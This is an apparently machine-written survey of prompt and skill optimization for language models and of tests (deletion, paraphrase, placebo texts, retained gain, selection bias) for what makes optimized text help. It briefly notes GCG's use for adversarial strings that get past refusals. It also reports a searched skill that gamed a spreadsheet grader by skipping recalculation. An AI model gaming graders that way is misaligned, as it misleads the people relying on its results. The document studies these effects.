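# Testing what makes optimized text help a particular language model: deletion, shuffling, format, paraphrase and attribution

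## Optimized text and the possible sources of its benefit

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes its input, called the prompt, as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Small changes to a prompt can change how often the model gets a task right, and since about 2020 researchers have written programs that search for good prompts. Without changing the model's parameters, such a program proposes a text, adds it to a set of tasks with known answers, scores the model's answers, and keeps the text if the score goes up.

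The reader model, or reader, is the model that receives the text and is scored. An optimized text is the text the search selects. It may be a prompt, an explanation, or a skill document, which is a file of instructions that an AI agent opens when a task matches the file's description. The gain is the reader's score with the optimized text minus its score with a stated baseline, usually the plain prompt the search started from.

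When optimized text raises a model's score, it shows that the text helps that model on that task under that grader, but not why. The text may contain good advice, it may only correct how the model formats its answers, or it may contain an odd string of tokens that this model happens to respond to. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by editing the text and scoring the model again.

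### One search from start to finish

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, ran such a search on competition mathematics problems from the LiveBench-Math benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was the reader and also wrote the new prompts. The search began with the prompt "Answer the given math question." In each of 20 rounds, the reader answered 20 training problems with one earlier prompt. The search then drew five groups of three failed answers, and for each group the model revised the prompt after reading the failures and the grader's feedback. The search tested each revision on its own three problems, and the best one that beat the prompt it revised was then scored on 98 calibration problems. After the last round, the search selected the prompt with the highest calibration score. On 98 further problems not used in the search, the reader scored 34.0% with the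 starting prompt and 67.7% with the selected one.

The winning prompt contains no theorem and hardly any advice on solving problems. Most of it concerns the form of the answer: put the final answer in a box, put exactly one letter there for a multiple-choice problem, write nothing afterwards, and stop before the length limit. Some of the problems include an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, and the winning prompt has a rule to ignore it. A prompt from a parallel run shows why: it quotes feedback in which the grader marked "EEEEE" wrong because the answer key had "E". Some of the 33.7 points may therefore come from problems that the reader could already solve.

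Zhou and Cheng suggest another explanation, that instructions drawn from failures improve reusable reasoning procedures, though they say their figures do not establish it. In a relevant comparison, the gain on these problems was 12.9 points when they asked the rewriting model to record formulas and facts, and 10.5 points when they forbade it to. Mathematical knowledge in the prompt seems to have mattered little, though each figure comes from a single search.

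In general terms the search looks for the text z that maximizes

(1/N) Σ μ(M(z, qᵢ), mᵢ)

where M is the reader, qᵢ is one of N tasks, mᵢ is the answer key for that task, and μ is the grader's score. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, give a broader version of this objective that covers systems of several connected models. The text z enters the expression only through its effect on M. The objective contains no term for whether z is true, readable or helpful to anyone else.

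### Three families of search

The oldest of the three families uses gradients to guide token swaps. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to make RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, judge whether film reviews were positive. The program appends a few blank positions to every review and fills them as follows.

1. It computes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the embedding at one position. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.)
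2. It multiplies that gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives a rough estimate of how much each swap would help.
3. It runs the reader with each of the most promising tokens, 10 or 100 of them, and keeps the best.

After many repetitions, the best text for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with text found this way, and 85.2% with the handwritten phrase "this movie was".

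Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, applies much the same idea to models that generate text from left to right. At each step, it considers swaps at every position, while AutoPrompt considers them at only one. Its main use has been to find adversarial strings, which make a model produce output its developers trained it to refuse. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, instead used GCG to find strings that reproduce a model's response to an ordinary sentence. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) had introduced such strings as "evil twins". They consist mostly of nouns and punctuation, and most of their tokens are rarer in the training data than those of the sentences they imitate.

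Computing gradients requires access to the reader's internals, which companies often do not give. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by using reinforcement learning. A small policy network picks the prompt's tokens one at a time, the reader attempts the task with the finished prompt, and the reader's score serves as the reward for training the policy network. On seven text-classification sets, five-token prompts from this method averaged 75.8%, against 68.6% for handwritten ones. The prompts are again mostly gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which the method produced for a task of rewriting sentences in a different tone.

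In the third family, a language model rewrites the prompt after reading what went wrong. The search by Zhou and Cheng belongs here. It was modeled on GEPA, a method for systems with one or more prompts (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *GEPA*). GEPA keeps a pool of candidates. It picks one, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and collects the reader's reasoning, the score and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model uses this record to revise the prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same batch than the version it came from, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a validation set.

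GEPA selects the next candidate to build on from the Pareto front, which consists of the candidates that achieve the top score on at least one validation task, excluding any that another candidate dominates. This keeps a prompt that solves a few hard tasks available even if its average score is poor. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38.0% to 69.0%. One starting instruction was a single line asking for a search query. GEPA replaced it with most of a page of readable advice, such as searching for the connected person or place that the first document mentions but does not describe.

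The difference in readability comes from how the candidates are generated. Token swaps and reinforcement learning can produce any string of tokens in the vocabulary, and very few of those strings are readable. When Deng and colleagues restricted their policy network to fluent prompts in the rewriting task, the score for preserving the original sentence's meaning fell from 72.1 to 52.4. A rewriting model like the one in GEPA produces fluent text by default. But fluency is weak evidence that the advice in a prompt causes the gain. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that prompts unrelated to the task, found by search, often matched or beat prompts from task-aware optimization.

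AutoPrompt and RLPrompt have been superseded as ways to improve task performance. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the goal of replacing handwritten prompts with such strings "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond well to ordinary language. The common optimizers in 2026 are GEPA; TextGrad, which passes written criticism back through a system; and MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. Much of the newest work optimizes skill documents. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lets a model add, delete or replace a limited number of passages at each step and keeps the result only if a validation score strictly improves. Its documents raised GPT-5.5's average across six benchmarks from 58.8% to 82.3%. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) uses a coding agent that inspects the reader's past attempts and rewrites the skills.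 On held-out spreadsheet tasks, these skills raised the number of successful attempts from 81 to 126 out of 312.

### Where a gain can come from

The most desirable source of a gain is useful content about the task. The advice on second searches in GEPA's HotpotQA prompt seems to be an example, since a human researcher could also follow it.

Instructions about output format are content too, but they may help only because of how answers are graded. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) count any answer in the wrong format as a wrong move. With their plain starting prompt, models that generate text gave illegal answers between 0.2% and 9.0% of the time, depending on the model, although the input listed every legal move. They attribute some of these errors to formatting and note that better format instructions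 could raise some models' scores without improving their chess.

Output form can also affect accuracy by giving the model room to reason. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) started from a prompt that required one JSON object and nothing else. GEPA's prompts raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 on HotpotQA from 19.3% to 53.6%. They also led the model to write out reasoning before the object, although the instruction to return only the object was usually still in the prompt. The grader looked for the first JSON object anywhere in the response, so it did not penalize this reasoning. However, under the 200-token limit, 27.5% of responses ended before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose to 62.2%. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately, so it probably contributed to the gain, but this is unproven.

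Layout is a third possible source of the benefit. Optimized prompts tend to have headings, numbered steps and bold type, and the model might respond to this formatting regardless of the wording.

It is hard to rule out that optimized text helps partly because of its length, or merely because it adds text to the prompt. Yang and colleagues argue that length does not explain SkillOpt's gains, because expert-written skills of 145 to 516 tokens scored lower. But SkillOpt's documents run from about 300 to 2,000 tokens, so the comparison does not control for length. Irrelevant text can also affect performance. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmful additions, and a prompt sprinkled with facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics contest from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the literal placeholder from the format instruction.

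Finally, the gain may depend on wording quirks, which are exact tokens that affect the model for reasons unrelated to their ordinary meaning. AutoPrompt's string for film reviews is an example. More than one model can share such quirks. Deng and colleagues found that gibberish prompts from smaller models often worked at least as well on larger ones, while prompts from larger models lost much of their effect on smaller ones.

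Five tests can help distinguish between these possible sources. Deletion removes tokens or passages. Shuffling changes the order of words, sentences or sections. Format stripping removes markup and keeps the words. Paraphrase changes the words, ideally without changing the meaning. A placebo test replaces the text with irrelevant material of the same length and layout. If a single source explained the whole gain, the tests should give the following results.

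| Source of the gain | Deletion | Shuffling | Format stripping | Paraphrase | Placebo text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful task content | Gain falls when the relevant advice goes | Survives reordering of self-contained sentences; falls when scrambled words lose their meaning | Survives | Survives | No gain |
| Output-format instructions | Gain falls when the format rules go, even if all other advice stays | Same as for task content | Survives if the rules remain as plain sentences | Survives | No gain |
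| Layout | Survives while headings and lists remain | Survives if the markup stays in place | Falls | Survives if the rewording keeps the markup | Similar gain |
| Length or extra context | Falls with the amount removed, whichever part it is | Survives | Survives | Survives at equal length | Similar gain |
| Wording quirks | Falls sharply when particular tokens go | Falls if the effect depends on order | Falls if the tokens that matter are punctuation or markup | Falls | No gain from an arbitrary placebo |

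Paraphrase is the natural test for wording quirks, but it gives the same result for good advice and for a rule about answer boxes. Deleting selected passages separates those two. The placebo text has to be chosen arbitrarily, because a search over irrelevant texts, as in *Spurious Prompts*, can find one with a quirk of its own. Real optimized texts probably combine several sources of benefit. If they do, each test should remove part of the gain, and the results won't exactly match any row of the table.

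### What the score leaves open

Held-out tasks guard against a text that fits only the problems used in the search. Over nine searches on an instruction-following benchmark, Zhou and Cheng measured an average gain of 10.7 points on the calibration problems but 2.9 on the test problems. However, the held-out test uses the same reader and grader as the search, so a text that depends on a peculiarity of either will still pass. *BONSAI* (Shastri, Eswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about skill documents. A single score cannot distinguish an overfit document, which does worse after small changes, from one whose altered versions also do well.

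The distinction matters when someone moves the text to another model. *GEPA* reports that prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by an average of 9.0 points over six benchmarks, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The transferred prompts did nearly as well on HotpotQA (a gain of 27.7 points, compared with 31.0) but much worse on LiveBench-Math (1.1, compared with 5.9). SkillOpt's spreadsheet document for GPT-5.4 added 21.1 points on that model but only 3.0 on the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, where a document optimized for the smaller model added 19.0. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimized prompt's advantage often fails to carry over to another benchmark or model.

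People differ even more from the reader that the search rewarded, and none of these scores involves a person using the text. For example, the grader in an earlier version of EvoSkill v2 compared the values stored beside a spreadsheet's formulas with the expected ones, without recalculating them. The search produced a skill that told the reader to repair the formula text and never recalculate. That instruction is fluent, a paraphrase would preserve it, and it raised the score, but it is bad advice for anyone who needs a correct spreadsheet.

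## Measuring how much of a gain survives an edit

A reader that already solves most tasks will still score well after an edit has destroyed everything useful in the text. The score of the edited text therefore means little on its own. Retained gain measures it from a baseline:

R = (S(edited) − S(baseline)) / (S(original) − S(baseline))

Here S is the reader's score on a set of tasks. R is 1 if the edited text works as well as the original and 0 if it works only as well as the baseline. R is below 0 if the edited text works worse than the baseline, and above 1 if it works better than the original.

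Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, had a language model reword agents' skills while keeping their meaning. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, one agent succeeded 76.9% of the time with its original skills, 64.3% with the reworded ones and 63.3% with none. The reworded skills kept 84% of the score but only 1.0 of the 13.6 points gained, so R is 0.07. Across the study's six combinations of training method and benchmark, R for rewording, calculated from the published scores, ranges from 0.07 to 0.86. Training changed the model's parameters along with the skills, so text optimized for an unchanged model may be less fragile.

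### Choosing the baseline

If G is the gain and L is the loss from the edit, S(original) − S(edited), then the fraction of the gain that survives is R = 1 − L/G. G depends on the baseline but L does not, so a weaker baseline raises R by making the same loss a smaller fraction of the gain.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two baselines on the same tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 85.2% of 250 competition mathematics problems with a one-line starting prompt, 87.2% with a hand-written prompt and 90.8% with GEPA's prompt. If a paraphrase of GEPA's prompt scored 88.8% (none was tested), R would be 0.64 measured from the starting prompt and 0.44 measured from the hand-written one. On HotpotQA, even the sign of the gain depends on the baseline. GEPA's prompt scored 1.5 points above the hand-written prompt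 but 0.6 below the starting prompt, so there is no gain to retain when measuring from the starting prompt.

The right baseline depends on the question. A no-text baseline shows whether the text helps at all, which suits skill documents, since an agent can work without them. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares rewritten skills with both the originals and no skill. Comparing with the starting prompt shows what the search added, but if that prompt specified the output format poorly, the gain will include the benefit of correcting the format instructions. Comparing with a simple hand-written prompt shows what the search added beyond a few minutes of a person's work. None of these baselines controls for length and layout, so a placebo text is needed for that.

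With any baseline, R is unstable when the gain is small. SkillOpt's document raised DeepSeek's score on the mathematics problems by 0.4 points, from 213 correct answers to 214. If an edit lost one correct answer, R would fall from 1 to 0, and if it added one, R would rise to 2. Medical researchers have the same problem with the "proportion mediated", the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports a share of 38.1%, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%, because the total effect was close to zero. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* adds that the share can be large even when the effects are too small to matter.

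It is safer to report L and G in points, each with an interval, and to compute R only when G is clearly above zero. Feng and colleagues' protocol flags any gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs, because losing it would be indistinguishable from noise.

### Simple search as a baseline

A stricter baseline is a prompt from a simpler search. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, built such a search to find out how much the elaborate parts of prompt optimizers contribute. A language model writes a prompt from a few randomly chosen training examples. The search scores that prompt on a small validation set, keeps it if it is the best so far, and repeats. It doesn't use the reader's failures or revise earlier prompts.

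With GPT-4.1 Mini as the reader, the average score over six benchmarks was 50.2% for the unoptimized prompts, 56.9% for MIPROv2, and 61.1% for both GEPA and the simple search. On average, GEPA gained 10.9 points over the unoptimized prompts and nothing over the simple search, which cost less ($7.70 per benchmark, compared with $11.34 for GEPA).

The two methods tied overall, but their results differed by task. GEPA did better on HotpotQA (65.0% to 59.0%) and LiveBench-Math, while the simple search did better on a privacy task and fact checking, and slightly better on instruction following. On HotpotQA, R depends heavily on the baseline. A paraphrase of GEPA's prompt that lost 3 points would have an R of 0.90 against the starting prompt but 0.50 against the simple search. When Chen gave the simple search six times the budget, it reached 63.7%, reducing GEPA's gain over it to 1.3 points.

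The exact tie might not recur if the experiment were repeated, since the scores come from single runs. Chen also raised the simple search's budget on the fact-checking benchmark after a weak first result of 45.7%. With that first result, the simple search's average would have been 59.6%. Even so, proposing prompts and keeping the best was enough to get most of GEPA's average gain in this comparison.

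### The selection effect

A text's score in a search is partly luck, because the text may happen to suit the particular items it was tested on. Keeping the highest scorer favors lucky texts, so the winner tends to score lower on fresh items even if nobody edits it, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose a search compares K candidates whose true gains have standard deviation s, and each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation e. On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

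κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. If s is 3 points and e is 6, the overstatement is 5.5 points with four candidates and 9.5 with sixteen. More items reduce e, and with it the overstatement.

The formula assumes a fresh set of items for each choice, whereas real searches reuse one set. Hu and Tang measured the effect of this reuse by having Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions and scoring the results on 600 held-out items. The final search score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the search used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. They found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores. With 16 validation items on Banking77, a task of classifying bank customers' questions, those scores implied a gain of 18.8 points, while the held-out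 gain was 1.2. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also reports that the overstatement grows with the number of candidates.

In an invented example, a baseline prompt scores 60 on any set of items. A search finds a text that scores 72 on the search items and 68 on fresh ones, and paraphrases of that text average 66 on the fresh items. If the text's original gain is calculated from its search score, the retained gain is R = (66 − 60)/(72 − 60) = 0.50, and rewording seems to have removed half the benefit. If it is calculated from the fresh score, R = (66 − 60)/(68 − 60) = 0.75. Selection accounts for 4 of the 6 points between 72 and 66, and rewording accounts for the other 2.

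The baseline, the original and the edited versions all need to be scored on the same fresh items. The original's score on the search items is partly luck, and a close paraphrase may keep an unknown part of that luck if it is scored on them too. When there are several paraphrases, the score to report is their average, because picking the best one would bring back the selection effect, this time inflating the paraphrases' score.

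The fresh set also has to be large. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, most of the 8-point gain in the example. Selection is not the only reason scores fall on new items. In Chen's audit, the simple search's instruction-following prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. If a search tried 20 prompts with a true accuracy of 50% on 30 items, the best would be expected to score only about 67%, so the validation items in Chen's experiment were probably also easier than the test items.

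Before running any edits, researchers can check whether luck could explain the search's whole gain. Giummarra and colleagues calculated the difference in score between the selected text and the starting text on each search task, then subtracted the mean difference so that the average gain was zero. They flipped the signs at random to simulate one useless candidate, repeated this for as many candidates as the search had tried, and recorded the largest average gain. Over 20,000 repetitions of this simulation, the median best gain for SkillOpt on the mathematics problems was 6.2 points. The real search had gained 6.0 points, which shrank to 0.4 on fresh problems. The simulation is only a rough guide because it treats candidates as independent, and successive revisions of one document are not.

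### Subtracting the loss of ordinary text

Rewording can lower scores even when nobody has optimized the wording. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models lost 6 to 10 points on school science questions when a model paraphrased the questions. Those were questions and not instructions, but the result is a warning against blaming every loss on the search. The remedy is to paraphrase a hand-written text too and subtract its loss:

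D = [S(x) − S(para(x))] − [S(h) − S(para(h))]

Here x is the optimized text, h is a hand-written text for the same task, and S(para(·)) is the average score over several paraphrases. In the invented example, paraphrasing lowers the score of x from 68 to 66. If it lowers the score of h from 64 to 63, then D is 1 point, and the other point of x's loss is no more than the hand-written text also loses.

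D is reliable only if h is chosen well. If h is a one-line prompt, the paraphraser has little to change, and if h barely beats the baseline, it has little benefit to lose. Either problem tends to make D too large. A better comparison uses several hand-written texts close to x in length, format and score, all given to the same paraphraser. These texts should not be chosen for their scores on the test items, since that would give them a selection effect of their own.

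A value of D near zero suggests that optimization did not make the text more dependent on its wording, but x and h may both still depend on wording.

### Three sources of noise

A measured loss would change if the researcher repeated the experiment with other tasks, other paraphrases or another set of sampled answers. The last source is decoding noise: most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the variation between tasks. For a score A on a task x,

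Var(A) = Varₓ(E[A | x]) + Eₓ(Var[A | x])

The first term is the variation in expected score between tasks, and the second is the average variation between answers to the same task. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the second term. Reducing the error from the first requires more tasks or a paired comparison, in which the reader attempts the same tasks with both texts and the analysis uses the difference in score on each task. Pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers.

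Decoding noise can look like an effect of the edit. When Feng and colleagues ran agents twice with identical skills, 6 to 8% of tasks changed between success and failure. When they reworded the skills, 13 to 23% changed. Without the repeated run, the rewording would have appeared to cause all of these changes.

Five paraphrases on 200 tasks produce 1,000 answers, but these carry less information than 1,000 independent answers would, because the five answers to one task tend to be right or wrong together. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each test question in six wordings and, for this reason, resampled whole questions when computing uncertainty. The equivalent for an edited prompt is to average over paraphrases and repeated answers within each task, subtract that average from the original text's average on the same task,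 and test the 200 differences. One suitable test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard-error formulas for paired and clustered data that serve the same purpose.

When the task is the unit of analysis, the result applies to new tasks but only to these five paraphrases. A claim about rewordings in general must also account for variation between paraphrases, and five is a small sample for estimating that.

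### Showing that a loss is small

A statistically non-significant drop doesn't show that a text's gain survived an edit, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real drop. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher states a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

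Chen's audit compared StablePrompt, which trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a version that skips the training. On language-understanding tasks, the trained version scored 76.7% and the untrained one 77.1%. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.3 to +2.0 points. These figures support equivalence within 3 points but don't rule out a difference of 1 or 2 points either way.

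For an edited text, the margin can come from the retained gain one wants to guarantee. If the gain is 8 points and at least three quarters of it should survive, the loss must be under 2 points. Only losses matter for this purpose, so a one-sided test is enough. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of tasks:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √p / m)²

where m is the margin and p is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. Singh compared original models with compressed copies and found a median p of 0.12, which gives 1,855 tasks for a 2-point margin. If the true loss is zero, a one-sided test of that size will succeed 80% of the time. Singh offers the formula for two-sided equivalence, but there it gives only about a 60% chance of success. Reaching 80% requires 1.28 in place of 0.842, or about 2,570 tasks.

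Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. For the ALFWorld agent that lost nearly all of its gain, rewording changed the outcome on 15.8% of tasks. At that rate, a one-sided 2-point margin needs about 2,440 tasks, though averaging repeated answers would reduce the number. With one answer per task and outcomes changing on 12% of tasks (p = 0.12), a test on 250 problems can reliably rule out only losses greater than about 5.4 points, nearly all of the 5.6 points that GEPA's prompt added for DeepSeek. The number of tasks needed also rises as the true loss approaches the margin. In the invented example, the paraphrases lose exactly 2 points, so no number of tasks would reliably show that the loss is under 2 points.

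## Placebo texts and irrelevant prompts

Scoring a placebo text, which keeps the optimized text's length and layout but changes its subject, splits the gain into two parts:

S(original) − S(baseline) = [S(original) − S(placebo)] + [S(placebo) − S(baseline)]

The first bracket estimates the benefit of the content. The second estimates the effect of adding any text of that length and format, which can be negative.

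Yang and Fan (2026) made this comparison in *Signal or Noise?* for 31 public skill documents on web development. Four models worked through programming projects with no skill document, with one suited to the project, and with a real but irrelevant one whose file size was within 5% of the suitable one's. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved within two attempts, over 117 pairings of skill and project.

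| Reader | Suitable skill vs. none | Irrelevant skill vs. none | Suitable vs. irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Suitable skills slightly harmed all four models on average, but for different reasons. With Sonnet and Qwen, an irrelevant placebo skill did most of the same harm or more. With GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the placebo made almost no difference, so the harm seems to come from the content of the suitable skills. But these content effects are small, and Sonnet's average with no skill varied by 4.4 points across three runs. The averages also hide large individual effects. On one project, Sonnet solved no tasks without a skill or with the placebo, but solved 18% with a skill that told it to give page elements visible text.

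### Building a placebo

A researcher can build a placebo for an optimized prompt as follows.

1. Count the optimized text's tokens with the reader's own tokenizer and aim for the same number. Equal file size is only an approximation.
2. Keep the headings, numbered steps, bold type and position in the prompt.
3. Change the subject, either by writing new sentences into the old layout or by borrowing a real text made for another task. The placebo in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), for example, gives advice about office supplies.
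4. Remove general advice that could help with almost any task, such as "check your work" or "answer briefly".
5. Decide whether to keep the output-format rules.

The last decision matters for a prompt like Zhou and Cheng's, which consists mostly of rules about the form of the answer. If the placebo omits those rules, the first bracket will include their benefit. A second placebo that keeps the rules and replaces everything else will show what the rest of the prompt adds.

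A placebo can also do harm, which makes the real content look better than it is. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model solved problems after reading a long series of worked solutions to other problems. Its accuracy was 16.4 points lower than with no solutions in the prompt, and 104 of its 192 wrong responses matched an answer to one of those other problems. A placebo should therefore contain nothing that the model could mistake for an answer. False information about the model's situation is also risky. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) replaced part of an agent's summary of its situation with invented facts in the same format, and the agent then looked things up 18% more often than with no summary.

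Because of this risk, a text should have to beat both the baseline and the placebo. İşcan (2026) applied this rule in *Form, Not Content?* to small code-writing models retrying tasks they had failed. One prompt described the pattern of past errors, and a placebo kept that prompt's structure without the relevant content. With four attempts per task, the models passed the visible tests on 10 of 40 hard tasks with the error information and on 12 with the placebo. The error information therefore did not beat the placebo, although İşcan notes that such a result does not show the two are equivalent.

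Using several placebos guards against an unlucky choice of any one. *Skill Following* (2026) estimated that using retrieved skills lowered two models' coding performance. The estimated effect was also negative when random skills, corrupted skills or filler replaced the normal skills, so poorly written skills can't be the only cause.

### Retrieved skills and needed skills

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a placebo with the one document that contains the information a task requires. Its library has 216,938 skills, some generated by a language model from papers and technical sources and others collected from public repositories. Nobody optimized these skills to raise a particular model's score, but the same experimental design would work for optimized text.

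Four models attempted programming and data-processing tasks from 51 domains under three conditions: no skills, the three skills whose titles best matched the task, and three fixed irrelevant skills of matching length. Two more sets of tasks required facts that the models could not know. The first used invented conventions, such as a custom checksum, that only an accompanying skill explained. The 18 tasks in the second asked for details of published studies, such as a reagent dose, that appear in one of the library's skills. For these two sets, a fourth condition supplied the needed skill.

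| Reader | Ordinary tasks: no skills | Ordinary tasks: retrieved skills | Ordinary tasks: placebo | Invented conventions: needed skill | Research details: needed skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

On the ordinary tasks, retrieved skills never beat the placebo. Haiku lost the most. Out of 1,979 tasks, it solved 77 fewer with retrieved skills and 57 fewer with the placebo than it did with no skill. Sha and colleagues attribute such losses to the extra context. On the other two sets, every model scored 0% with no skill, the placebo or retrieved skills, so the whole score achieved with the needed skill is due to that skill.

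This does not show that good content is useless to a model that already knows the subject, because the ordinary tasks had no condition with a well-chosen skill. The retrieved skills may have been irrelevant too. The search looked only at titles, and for the research questions it returned documents such as a TensorFlow recipe even though the right skill was in the library. The placebo was bound to score 0% on those questions, because no text without the fact could supply the answer. A placebo is more informative when the model can solve some tasks without help, as it can on most benchmarks used in prompt optimization.

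### Early experiments with irrelevant instructions

Researchers compared instructions with irrelevant text before most current optimizers existed. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave a model pairs of passages and had it judge whether one implied the other. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the passages. Instructive templates asked the real question, for example "Are we justified in saying that". Misleading ones asked a different question, such as whether the passage was sports news. Irrelevant ones inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about cooking bonito flakes, and null ones added no words.

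Most of the tests gave the models a small number of solved examples, usually as training data (4 to 256 examples). In these tests, the models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, and far worse with null templates. Adding some text helped, but its content made little difference. The choice of answer words mattered more. When a small model called ALBERT had to answer "no" for yes and "yes" for no, its median accuracy after 32 examples fell by 22.2 points.

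The model most sensitive to meaning was T0++, which its developers had trained to follow many kinds of instructions. With no examples, it still scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%. Webson and Pavlick doubted that models use instructions as people do. Null templates did badly, which is evidence against another possibility they considered, that the models were ignoring the templates altogether.

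Their argument assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this assumption on crowd workers and found it wrong. When the inserted sentence was a complaint about Middle English inflections, people still judged whether one sentence implied the other and scored 79%, compared with 75% for GPT-4. People and most models differed only on misleading instructions, where people answered the question they were given while most models still judged implication. GPT-4 behaved more like the people. A high score with a placebo may therefore mean only that the task is obvious from its inputs, so a placebo needs to be compared with a no-text baseline.

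### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

Webson and Pavlick chose their irrelevant sentences before testing them. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues instead searched for irrelevant prompts that raise the score. For each benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidates, with instructions not to mention the subject or how to solve the task. A filter then rejected any candidate containing a forbidden word, such as "equation", "calculate" or "number" for mathematics. The researchers scored the remaining candidates on training questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three such rounds, they used a validation set to choose the final prompt.

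The experiment covered four readers and seven benchmarks in mathematics, murder mysteries, medicine, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers ran seven standard prompts, such as "think step by step", and PromptWizard, an optimizer that may write about the task. These are the average accuracies:

| Reader | Best standard prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts found by search |
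|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

Batorski and colleagues conclude that prompts unrelated to a task can steer a model as effectively as prompts about it. But the filter only removed words, so the prompts could still contain advice. The instructions to the prompt writer asked for prompts that "subtly induce a disciplined response style", and suggested devices such as allowing only one final utterance. OLMo's prompt for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, describes a lighthouse keeper who ignores the clouded lenses and keeps the clear one, an allegory for eliminating wrong options. The search also produced one prompt per model for all seven benchmarks. The one for Qwen3.5-27B, which averaged 73.3%, explicitly tells the model to discard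 any introduction, conclusion or explanation. Neither prompt would pass the fourth step in building a placebo.

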